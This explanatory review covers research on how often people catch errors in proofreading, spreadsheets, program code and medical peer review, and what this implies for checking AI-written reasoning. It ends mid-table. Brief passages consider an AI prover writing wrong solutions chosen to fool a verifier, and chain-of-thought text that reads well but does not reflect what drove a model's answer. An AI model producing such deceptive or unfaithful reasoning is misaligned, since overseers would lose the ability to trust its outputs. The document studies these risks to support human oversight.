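# How well people catch errors in written reasoning, and what it takes to call AI output checkable

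## What counts as catching an error, and how is it measured?

Checking means reading a piece of reasoning to find out whether it is right. Proofreaders check prose, auditors check spreadsheets, programmers check one another's code, journal referees check scientific papers, and mathematicians check proofs. All of them miss some errors, and researchers in psychology, software engineering and medicine have spent decades measuring how many and what affects the number.

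AI systems can produce candidate solutions to research problems faster than experts can review them (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*). If people can reliably tell the right outputs from the wrong ones, they can use the right ones without having to trust the system that wrote them. Experiments can test whether people can do this, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts as catching an error.

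### Knowing what there was to find

Counting missed errors requires a list of the errors in the text. In a seeded-error experiment, the experimenters have one because they inserted the errors themselves.

A trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, shows the steps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers, each describing a randomised controlled trial (a study that assigns participants to groups by chance). They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each paper. They then sent the papers to several hundred of the journal's reviewers with the usual guidance and a three-week deadline. Two researchers, who did not know whose report they were reading, separately counted the major errors each reviewer mentioned. Using two raters helps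 because it can be unclear whether a vague complaint about a paper's statistics counts as finding the planted error. The raters' counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The catch rate is the share of errors that checkers flag. *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, a catch rate of 29%.

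A catch rate applies only to the mix of errors that the experimenters chose to plant. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial with doctors in training, used ten errors per manuscript, made by deliberately breaking the published guidelines on what a medical paper must report. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, a review of research on human error, reports that people catch most typing slips in a spreadsheet but almost none of the faults in its overall model, such as omissions. Panko also describes "Cassandra errors", which are hard to prove even after someone notices them. A checker who notices one but can't prove it may get no credit.

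Seeding has other weaknesses, several of which Schroter and colleagues listed for their own trial. The reviewers knew the papers belonged to a study, which may have made some careless and others unusually careful. Some found the original articles through a literature search, and then either assumed the work must be good or looked harder for the planted errors. The papers were also much worse than those the journal normally sends out for review. Fewer than half of the reviewers approached took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed. However carefully errors are planted, the original paper may also contain mistakes of its own, and a reviewer who finds one gets no credit for it.

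The main alternative is to use natural errors, which authors made unprompted and which were discovered later. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' own authors had since corrected. They used the collection to test AI verifiers, but it would also work for testing human checkers. Because the errors arose in real papers, they are realistically subtle and varied.

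The list is incomplete, so when a verifier flags a step that no author has ever corrected, the flag may be a false alarm or a real error that nobody had noticed. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat their count of false alarms as an upper bound. A manual review in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) supports this caution. It covered proofs that AI verifiers had rejected but the answer key listed as correct, and most of the stronger models' rejections pointed to real, critical errors that the annotators had overlooked.

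Errors can also stay hidden until someone looks for them with the right tools. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven mathematical preprints that OpenAI released after an internal review. OSVerify, an error-finding system built by Nie and colleagues, then found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived revision, but anyone who had already used the preprints as examples of correct text would have mislabeled all eleven.

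Much new research has no key, so the remaining option is to give the same text to several checkers and compare their findings. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is reassuring only if the checkers would not all make the same mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted work in economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that goes undetected because both the author and the verifier accept it. Barkallah and colleagues made a key from expert opinion by taking 24 errors in 16 AI-written proofs from referees' reports, so the key is only as good as the referees. The proofs came from a benchmark of unpublished research problems, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

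Experimenters can combine the designs. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, planted 90 errors in 15 papers to see how many an AI checker would miss. It also had people review every flag in 60 published papers that the checker had flagged, to see how many were false alarms. Few experiments with human checkers combine the designs, which takes more work than using either alone.

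### One study, three numbers

Even with a perfect answer key, "the share of errors caught" can mean several things. Suppose ten checkers read the same proof, which contains five seeded errors. Only the error in step 7 invalidates the conclusion.

Each checker could report five errors, so there are 50 possible finds. The checkers make 15, so the share of errors found is 30%. Six of the ten checkers judge the proof as a whole to be wrong, so the rejection rate is 60%. Four of those six point to step 7, while the other two object to steps that don't undermine the conclusion. Localisation, which means pointing to the step where the error lies, therefore succeeds 40% of the time. An author could report any of these three figures as the detection rate.

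The *BMJ* trial shows the same spread between measures. Untrained reviewers found, on average, only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper (24%), yet 76% of them correctly recommended rejecting it. On localisation, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

One reason for the gap is that checkers may stop once they have found enough to condemn a text. *The Peer Review Process*, a review article, describes a 1998 experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper and no reviewer spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers. In letters by Greenhalgh and Wells in *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing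 three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if they wanted a longer list, which they never requested. That review reached the right verdict but would score poorly on a count of errors found.

A correct verdict is enough for an editor who only has to decide whether to publish, but an author who has to repair the text needs to know where all the errors are. Barkallah and colleagues report a stricter measure called coverage, which is the share of flawed proofs in which the verifier flagged every known error. Requiring checkers to locate errors also gives some protection against lucky guesses, because a checker who tosses a coin gets about half the verdicts right but will seldom pick out the faulty line of a long proof.

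A rejection rate also depends on how bad a text has to be before it counts as wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that proofs in the third batch of First Proof problems could pass with minor errors that their authors could readily correct, so the pass rates may include flawed proofs.

### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate

A checker who calls every text wrong has a catch rate of 100% but is useless, so an experiment also has to include correct texts and report the false-alarm rate, the share of correct texts (or correct steps) that checkers flag as wrong. Many experiments do not. In the *BMJ* trial, 92% of reviewers who had worked through a self-teaching package rejected the second paper, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. The trained reviewers also named about one more planted error each, so they probably did learn something. But all three papers deserved rejection,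 so the trial could not show whether the training had also made reviewers more likely to reject good papers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates the two possibilities. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain it in terms that apply easily to checking. Each text makes the checker suspicious to some degree. Wrong texts arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap because some errors are hard to see and some correct arguments look odd. The checker sets a threshold of suspicion, called the criterion, and flags every text that exceeds it.

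The catch rate can rise because the checker gets better at telling wrong texts from right ones, which shrinks the overlap, or because the checker lowers the criterion and flags more texts of both kinds. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the average levels of suspicion for the two kinds of stimulus are two standard deviations apart, and a low criterion produces a catch rate of 93% with a false-alarm rate of 31%. Raising the criterion by one standard deviation lowers those rates to 69% and 7%, although the checker's ability stays the same.

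The usual measure of that ability is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A checker who flags right and wrong texts equally often has a d′ of 0.

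Suppose checker A flags 80% of the wrong texts and 40% of the right ones, while checker B flags 60% of the wrong texts and 10% of the right ones. Then d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09, for A, and 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53, for B. MRC CBU's lookup table, *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, gives the same values.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong texts flagged (catch rate) | 80% | 60% |
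| Right texts flagged (false-alarm rate) | 40% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Correct verdicts on 50 wrong and 50 right texts | 70 | 75 |

A catches more of the wrong texts, but B is better at telling wrong texts from right ones. The formula also allows a fairer comparison, at the same rate of false alarms. If B flagged 40% of the right texts, as A does, B should catch about 90% of the wrong ones. If A flagged only 10% of the right texts, as B does, A's catch rate should fall to about 43%. A may still be more useful than B as they are now where a missed error does far more harm than a needless second look, although telling B to be more suspicious would be better still.

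Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, so remedies aimed at restoring their sharpness would fail. They also note that in the 1940s it seemed mysterious that radiologists read the same X-ray differently. Part of the explanation was that some radiologists were readier than others to call an image abnormal. Checkers who disagree about a proof may differ in the same way.

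d′ has its limits. It is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of text, with equal spread, and yes-or-no verdicts give no means of testing this. Experimenters who want to test it must ask checkers for graded ratings of confidence. The formula also breaks down when a checker catches everything or raises no false alarms at all, because z is then infinite. That happens easily in small experiments, and one common correction adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms before computing the rates.

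Another way to account for both rates is to cap one and measure the other. Nie and colleagues judge an AI verifier by how many invalid solutions it rejects while rejecting less than a set share of valid ones.

Studies of AI verifiers often report precision instead of a false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it depends on the base rate, which is the share of texts that are wrong before checking. When half of the texts are wrong, 86% of B's flags are right, but when one in ten is wrong, only 40% are, although B has not changed. The number of errors that remain after checking depends just as much on the base rate. Papers also differ in what they call a "false positive". Barkallah and colleagues use it for a sound step flagged as wrong, but elsewhere it can mean a wrong solution that the verifier accepted.

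### Legible, checkable and faithful

The comparisons so far have been between different checkers on the same texts, but one can also compare texts by how well the same checkers do on them. Legibility is how well written reasoning lets a given reader tell right output from wrong. This sense of the term comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained AI systems on school mathematics problems to write solutions that a weaker system could check.

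Kirchner and colleagues define checkability through two properties. Call the system that writes solutions the prover and the one that judges them the verifier. In the strict form:

- Completeness: for every problem, the prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: for every problem, the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including a prover that is trying to deceive it.

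Each property is worthless alone. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, and one that accepts everything never turns away a correct solution.

No person or AI model meets the strict form outside fully formal languages, so Kirchner and colleagues relax it. They require the prover to be right usually, and the verifier to accept most of the prover's correct solutions and seldom accept wrong ones from a limited range of attempts to fool it. By the corresponding definition for human checkers, outputs are checkable when stated checkers, with stated time and aids, accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones at stated rates. The completeness rate is then 100% minus the false-alarm rate, and the soundness rate is the catch rate for wrong outputs. Texts like those in the example would be checkable by B at 90% completeness and 60% soundness, and by A at 60% completeness and 80% soundness.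 The prover's accuracy is better kept as a separate figure, since an author who is often wrong may still make errors that are easy to see.

Soundness is the harder of the two to establish, because the rate at which checkers reject wrong outputs depends on which ones the experimenter tries. Checkers who reject 90% of an AI system's ordinary mistakes might reject a much smaller share of mistakes that a system selected to look convincing.

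Some researchers use "legibility" more loosely, to mean that a text is easy to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), for example, scores legibility by having an AI model rate how easy the reasoning is to follow. This doesn't measure how easy the reasoning is to check, since a fluent proof can contain an error that is hard to find. Referees can tell exposition apart from correctness. In First Proof's third batch, they marked the two separately, and the best system passed nine problems out of ten on correctness but earned full marks for exposition on only four.

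AI models commonly write out a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to an answer, and the chain is faithful if it describes how the model really reached that answer. A chain can be faithful even when some of its steps are wrong, according to the instructions for annotators in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025). *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several tests of faithfulness, none of which requires anyone to judge whether the reasoning is right. One test asks the model for the answer without the reasoning to see whether it stays the same, and another inserts a mistake into the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

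Kirchner and colleagues note that either property can occur without the other. A referee can check a published proof even though it seldom records the false starts that led to it. Conversely, a legible chain of thought may be a poor guide to what influenced the model's answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example in which a model working on a geometry problem wrote two similar sentences, at different points, questioning whether it had made an error. The researchers restarted the model many times from each point and found that the first sentence made no difference to the final answer, while the second raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%.

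## How many errors do people find in prose, spreadsheets and program code?

People who proofread single sentences for spelling find about nine in ten misspellings that produce a non-word, but in longer passages they find only about four in ten errors of meaning. In spreadsheet experiments, a checker working alone finds about 60% of the seeded errors on average, and in most experiments with program code the figure is 40% or lower. These figures are the share of errors found, not the share of whole texts judged correctly. The people, tasks and error lists differed, so a gap of a few percentage points between two settings means little.

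### Misspellings, wrong words and wrong meanings

A misspelling such as "trcak" for "track" is easy to catch because a reader can reject the word without reading the rest of the sentence. Schotter et al. (2014) asked 48 people aged 18 to 25 to proofread 90 sentences for spelling errors only. A third of the sentences contained a word with two letters swapped. Each sentence stayed on the screen until the reader pressed a button, and readers were told whenever they answered wrong. They caught 89% of the misspellings and wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct sentences.

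In a second experiment the errors were real words in the wrong place, such as "trial" for "trail" in "on the trial behind the high school". The catch rate fell to 81%, and false alarms rose slightly, to 3% or 4%. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.53, compared with 3.05 for the non-words, so a stricter criterion cannot explain the lower catch rate.

These were close to ideal conditions, with short texts, one kind of error and no hurry. Panko summarised proofreading research more broadly in 2008 and put the catch rate at 85% to 95% for non-words and about 70% for real words in the wrong place.

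*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) used longer texts and mixed the kinds of error. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 proofread passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight misspellings, eight grammatical errors and eight errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun" or two swapped words. Readers had seven minutes per passage, or about 50 words a minute, a fifth of normal reading speed. They found and corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammatical errors and 39% of the errors of meaning.

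Readers had to correct errors as well as notice them, but they seldom had trouble correcting them. Shafto printed the errors in half of the passages in bold italics, and readers failed to correct only 7% of these. They overlooked 39% of the errors in the unmarked passages. The bold type helped most with errors of meaning, raising the share corrected by 37 percentage points. Readers could usually correct an error of meaning once they knew where it was, so they already had the knowledge to recognise it.

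Readers caught an average of 39% of the errors of meaning, but the standard deviation between readers was 26 percentage points. If every reader had a 39% chance of catching each of the 16 such errors in the unmarked passages, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 12 points, so much of the spread must reflect real differences between people. Age accounts for some of it. The younger group found and corrected 66% of all errors and the older group 53%, although the older readers did as well as the younger ones on misspellings. Readers with larger vocabularies also did better, but the time people said they spent reading or writing made no measurable difference.

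Natural errors in edited text seem even harder to find. In *Man or machine* (Bick, Blom and colleagues, 2024), three language professionals separately marked the errors in about 200,000 words of Danish newspaper text, half from 1999 and half from 2019. Two of them worked for the Danish Language Council, which sets the country's official spelling. A spelling and grammar program checked the same text. The answer key included everything that at least one professional or the program had flagged and that the group agreed was wrong after discussion.

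The three professionals each found 46% to 57% of the listed errors in the older articles and 36% to 44% in the newer ones. Between 88% and 100% of the errors they flagged were real. All three marked the same error in only 18% of cases in the older articles and 15% in the newer ones.

Two things likely explain why professionals did worse here than students did on Schotter's sentences. The newspapers had probably proofread or spellchecked the articles before printing them, which would have removed the easiest errors. The answer key also included breaches of official rules on hyphens and compound words, some of which a competent reader might not regard as mistakes. A checker who doesn't know the rule can miss such an error even while looking straight at it.

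### Why reading for sense hides errors

Readers miss some errors that they would recognise instantly if someone pointed them out. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews experiments in which adults read single sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. After the test sentences, the experimenters asked whether anything had been wrong. In the main experiment on repeated and missing words, they asked comprehension questions after the other sentences so that people would read for meaning instead of looking for mistakes.

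| Error | Example | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | Amanda jumped off the the swing | 46% |
| Missing "the" | Amanda jumped off swing | 67% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | The boy on sat the school bus | about 86% |
| Repeated noun | Amanda jumped off the swing swing | about 90% |

Skipping over words explains only part of this. Readers whose eyes landed on both copies of "the" still noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. When they missed it, their eyes moved as they would over a correct sentence, without pausing or going back. Slower readers did slightly better than faster ones, but people were not reading unusually fast when they missed an error.

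Slow reading did not help children either. Seventeen children aged seven and eight reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the", although they often looked at both copies of the word. They also reported an error in 17% of the correct sentences, so they showed little sign of detecting the repetition.

Huang and Staub favour an explanation known as rational inference. A reader wants to know what the writer meant, and the words on the page are imperfect evidence of that, because writers make slips and readers misperceive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular intended message, given the words seen, follows this proportion:

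P(intended message | words seen) ∝ P(intended message) × P(words seen | intended message)

The first factor on the right is how plausible the message is in itself, and the second is how likely it is that a slip would turn that message into the words on the page. When both are high, the reader understands the intended message and may never notice the error.

This explains why people often mentally supply the missing "to" in "The mother gave the candle the daughter" but seldom delete the "to" from "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Writers easily drop a short word, but few add one by accident. Similarly, the eye could easily have processed a single "the" twice, but this is much less plausible for a noun.

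The same inference can produce false alarms. Huang and Staub describe an experiment in which readers of Hebrew seemed to see grammatical errors in correct sentences because the correct reading required a very unusual sentence structure.

According to the theory, readers perceive the error before they correct it, but their eye movements show no sign that they noticed it. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two words in mind briefly before fitting either into the sentence, and settle on the sensible order before any conflict arises. A rival theory is that readers recognise several words at once and lose track of their order. That could explain why people miss swapped words, but it is unclear how it would explain why they overlook omitted words, or why a doubled "the" is so much harder to notice than a doubled noun.

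In *Proofreading errors on the word the*, Healy (1980) treated mistakes on this word as evidence about the units of reading. On this account, people read a very common word as a whole, so they pay little attention to its letters.

People who read for sense can also miss a false statement. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's, an error psychologists call the Moses illusion. The experimenters had warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, participants who knew the relevant facts still gave answers like "two" to such questions 52% of the time. The rate fell to 26.5% when people judged statements true or false and the wrong name came at the beginning. It fell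 to zero when the wrong name was Nixon, so the false detail has to be related in meaning to the true one for people to miss it.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the wrong name but answer anyway, either to be cooperative or because they do not care. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a false premise, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. Students fell for 49% of the false questions, with a standard deviation of 21 points between individuals. In a second experiment, 200 online workers fell for about half, and the figure was still 52% when the researchers counted only questions for which the person could later supply the right name.

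In the third experiment, the researchers paid some of the 315 students 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one. These students fell for 40% of the false questions and correctly identified 45%, while students who received only a flat fee fell for 48% and identified 40%. The number of correct answers overall did not differ reliably between the groups. Greater effort may help a little, but it does not come close to removing the illusion.

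Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that expertise in the subject weakens the illusion. In two experiments in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, a hard-to-read font also weakened it. But the font made people less likely to answer sound questions correctly too, so it may only have made them more willing to flag questions in general.

In the experiments in *Proofreading familiar text*, people found misspellings faster and more accurately in passages they already knew, even though a reader who knows what comes next might seem to have less reason to look at the words. Readers who don't have to work out what a passage means may have more attention left for how it is written.

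### Spreadsheets and the things that are missing

Someone checking a spreadsheet has to decide whether each formula computes the right quantity and whether the sheet includes everything it should. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, pooled nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the errors on average. In one of these, Panko's own 1999 experiment, people working alone found 63% of the errors before meeting in teams to compare notes.

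In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, participants found 56% of the errors. Panko (2007) notes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that qualified accountants found slightly more errors than business students, and that people experienced with spreadsheets finished sooner than beginners but found no more errors.

The averages combine easy errors with ones that hardly anyone finds. In 2004 Anderson tested experienced spreadsheet developers on 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors. Half of the errors had catch rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. No developer found all 14.

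Omissions are among the hardest errors to find. Panko's 2008 review gives rough catch rates for three classes of spreadsheet error, and the 2016 review reports how often each class occurred in two experiments where people built spreadsheets from a written description. Together, these figures show how much the overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors.

| Class of error | Approximate catch rate | Share of errors made, first task | Share of errors made, second task |
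|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, such as typing errors or pointing to the wrong cell | 85–99% | 23% | 3% |
| Faulty logic in a formula | 40–60% | 45% | 44% |
| Omissions and other faults in the overall model | about 0% | 31% | 53% |

If checkers caught each class at the middle of its range, they would find about 44% of the errors from the first task and about 25% of those from the second. These figures are rough because the studies defined the classes slightly differently. But they suggest that an experimenter who plants mostly slips and faulty formulas will measure a higher catch rate than checkers would achieve on the errors people actually make.

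The second task produced unusually many omissions because of its wording. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days to build a wall, and many participants left out the number of workers, days or hours when they calculated the cost. The resulting formula looks sensible, so to find the error a checker has to go back to the instructions and work out what the formula should contain.

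For the same reason, quickly checking whether the figures look reasonable offers little protection. Panko found no evidence that this common practice substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones.

Even when checkers catch most errors, most spreadsheets can still contain one. Panko reports that in 14 experiments with 967 people, participants made an error in 3.9% of cells on average. Suppose the final figure in a spreadsheet depends on 100 formulas, each with a 3.9% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. If a checker finds and corrects 60% of the errors, the chance for each formula drops to 1.56%, but the chance that at least one is still wrong is about 79%. To cut that to 10%, the checker would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

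This arithmetic assumes that errors occur independently and are equally easy to find, but some errors are much harder to find than others, and some may cancel out or make no difference to the result. Still, commercial auditors and other inspectors spent several days on each of the 85 working spreadsheets that Panko lists and found errors in 94% of them, so the starting point is realistic.

### Program code

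People who inspect program code alone catch 20% to 40% of the errors, according to seven studies cited in Panko's 2016 review. In one of them, by Johnson and Tjahjono in 1997, participants found an average of 23% of seeded errors. Panko's 2008 review gave a range of 40% to 60%, but cited only an earlier compilation of his own. The lower range has better support because it is based on named experiments.

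Companies knew from practice that a lone inspector was not enough. In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, published a procedure for inspecting code in teams, which became the model for most later ones. It has five steps:

1. The author explains to the team what the code is supposed to do and how it is organised.
2. Each member studies the code and its specification alone.
3. The team meets, and one member talks through the code piece by piece while the others point out errors. A moderator runs the meeting, makes sure that someone records every error, and stops the team from discussing how to fix them.
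4. The author corrects the errors.
5. The moderator checks the corrections and can order another inspection if the changes are extensive.

The early steps matter because many faults are invisible to someone who has only the code. Panko points out that inspectors have to understand the requirements to notice that something is missing. Teams also find more errors than individuals, and inspectors are supposed to work slowly.

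*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared code reading with two kinds of testing. The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation, who had an average of ten years' experience. Each person checked three of four small programs. The four programs contained 34 faults in all. Two had only natural errors, made by the original programmers, and the other two had a mixture of natural and seeded errors.

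Participants used three methods:

- **Code reading.** The reader works out what each small part of the program does, combines these into an account of the whole, and compares that account with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The tester uses the specification to choose inputs, runs the program, and compares the output with what the specification requires.
- **Structural testing.** The tester studies the code and chooses inputs that make every statement run at least once.

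The professionals found more faults, and more per hour, by reading than by either kind of testing. If anything, the experiment favoured testing, because the professionals mainly used functional testing in their own work and the programs contained no comments to help a reader. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a report on a NASA experiment with the same three methods, also ranks code reading first for both the number of errors found and cost.

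The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group the three methods did not differ. The best method also depended on the type of fault. Reading was better for interface faults, which are errors in how parts of a program pass information to one another. Functional testing was better for control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch or repeats a step the wrong number of times.

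Basili and Selby also asked participants to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. Code readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. A checker who knows roughly how many faults remain can at least ask for a second check.

Testing also requires human judgment. A test may produce a wrong output that the tester fails to notice, and Basili and Selby counted such cases separately from faults that the test never exposed. The tester also needs an independent way to know the right output, which software engineers call an oracle. Panko argues that spreadsheets seldom have one, because the spreadsheet's calculation is usually the only one anybody has done. In that case, reading the formulas is the more practical check.

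Researchers have repeated this kind of experiment several times, and Lott and Rombach (1996) survey four of these experiments in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*. They compare such repetitions with the classroom experiment in which physics students try to reach the accepted value for the charge on the electron. Because there is no accepted value for the share of faults that programmers catch, Lott and Rombach think that repetitions should aim to discover why the results vary. They also warn that experiments with students and very small programs are easy to control, but researchers may learn little from them about professionals who work on large systems.

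### Why industry reports higher rates

Error-detection rates from industry are often much higher than those from the laboratory. Panko wrote in 2007 that one round of team inspection typically removes 60% to 80% of the errors in a program. Panko also cited figures in which several rounds of testing reduce errors from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.3%, a reduction of well over 80%. In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment, by contrast, teams of three found an average of 44% of the seeded errors, and the best team found 63%.

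Some of this difference may be real. Professional teams may have more time and know the system better, and several rounds of checking give them more chances to find faults. But the two kinds of figure also have different denominators. An experimenter who planted 14 errors knows there were at least 14 to find, whereas a company knows only about the errors that somebody eventually found, through inspection, later testing or a customer's complaint.

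Suppose a program contains 100 faults. Inspectors find 50 of them, and testers and customers later find another 15. The company divides 50 by the 65 faults it knows about and reports that inspection caught 77%, although the true figure is 50%. If later testing had been less thorough and only 7 more faults had been found, the company would have reported 88%, even though the inspectors had found the same 50 faults.

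The Danish newspaper study gives an idea of how large this effect can be. In the 2019 articles, all three people missed 23.6% of the errors in the key, and only the computer program found them. Without the program, the key would have left these errors out, and individual catch rates would have ranged from 47% to 57% instead of from 36% to 44%, although nobody would have found any more errors.

Even the longer key was probably incomplete. Nearly a third of the errors in the older articles, and almost half of those in the newer ones, were found by only one of the four checkers, and Bick and colleagues conclude that each additional proofreader can be expected to find more. Any catch rate based on known errors is therefore an upper limit on the share of all errors that people caught.

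## How many flaws do peer reviewers find in scientific papers?

Before publishing a paper, a journal editor usually sends it to outside experts, who list its faults and recommend accepting, rejecting or revising it. In three experiments with planted flaws, reviewers for medical journals named on average about a quarter to a third of the main flaws, roughly the share that code inspectors find when working alone. In two of the experiments, more than half of the reviewers still recommended rejecting the paper.

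### Three experiments with planted flaws

The 1998 experiment in which Trisha Greenhalgh unknowingly took part mainly tested the effects of anonymity. Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and, with the authors' permission, changed it to contain eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 replied. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and others did not, and some had to sign their reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, according to an abstract in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*. Neither hiding the names nor requiring signatures reliably changed how many weaknesses reviewers commented on, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

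One group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing it was part of a study. These reviewers did not differ reliably from the others, which partly addresses the concern that reviewers in the later *BMJ* trial behaved unusually because they knew about the research.

Hiding the authors' names may have affected the verdicts, however. Reviewers who did not know the names found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but had about half the odds of recommending rejection. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0, and 1.0 would mean no effect.

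For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious manuscript containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. It described a trial in which the drug propranolol, injected into a vein, supposedly relieved migraine better than a placebo. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. Reviewers failed to identify two thirds of the major errors, according to the paper's abstract, which Sullivan (2024) reproduces in *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?*.

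The *BMJ* trial was the largest of the three, and it tested the same reviewers on three papers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing. Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. The reviewers also found about one of the five minor errors.

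| Journal and year of publication | Reviews | Flaws planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 221 | 8 weaknesses | about 25% |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 major errors | about 34% |
| | | 13 minor errors | about 23% |
| *BMJ*, 2004 and 2008 | 418–522 per paper | 9 major errors per paper | 29–34% |
| | | 5 minor errors per paper | 17–22% |

The results are close, considering that different people wrote the flaws and decided which were major. But all three experiments used medical papers, and two of them drew their reviewers from the *BMJ*, so they are weak evidence about reviewers in physics or economics.

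Reviewers varied a good deal in how many errors they reported. On the first paper of the larger *BMJ* trial, the average was 2.58 errors and the standard deviation was 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. So some reviewers must have been better at finding errors, or more thorough in writing them down.

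### Which flaws reviewers notice

In all three papers, reviewers in the larger *BMJ* trial caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Random assignment tends to make the treatment groups alike at the start. If the assignment is biased, healthier patients may end up in one group, and a difference in results may have nothing to do with the treatment. Anyone who knows how trials work can spot the bias from the description of the method alone.

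Reviewers tended to miss certain errors, including those about the study's context, which Schroter and colleagues particularly warn editors about. In the propranolol manuscript, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the claim in one part of the paper with the numbers in another. That may make it harder to see than a fault in a single passage, much as proofreaders catch misspellings more easily than errors of meaning.

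Many reviewers rightly recommended rejecting the manuscript without noticing that its conclusions were unsupported. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 (59%) recommended rejection, but only about 32% of reviewers noticed this flaw. Even if everyone who noticed it recommended rejection, more than two in five of the 117 must have done so for other reasons. An author who corrected only the faults these reviewers listed could have resubmitted a paper whose main claim was still unsupported.

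A paper's conclusion can also affect how many errors reviewers find. Reviewers detected more errors in a trial report that found no difference between treatments than in an otherwise identical report with a positive result, according to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010).

### What a short course changed

The larger *BMJ* trial tested whether training makes reviewers better. After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues invited one group to a full-day workshop on what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. They sent a second group exercises on the same material by post, and gave a third group no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

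| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
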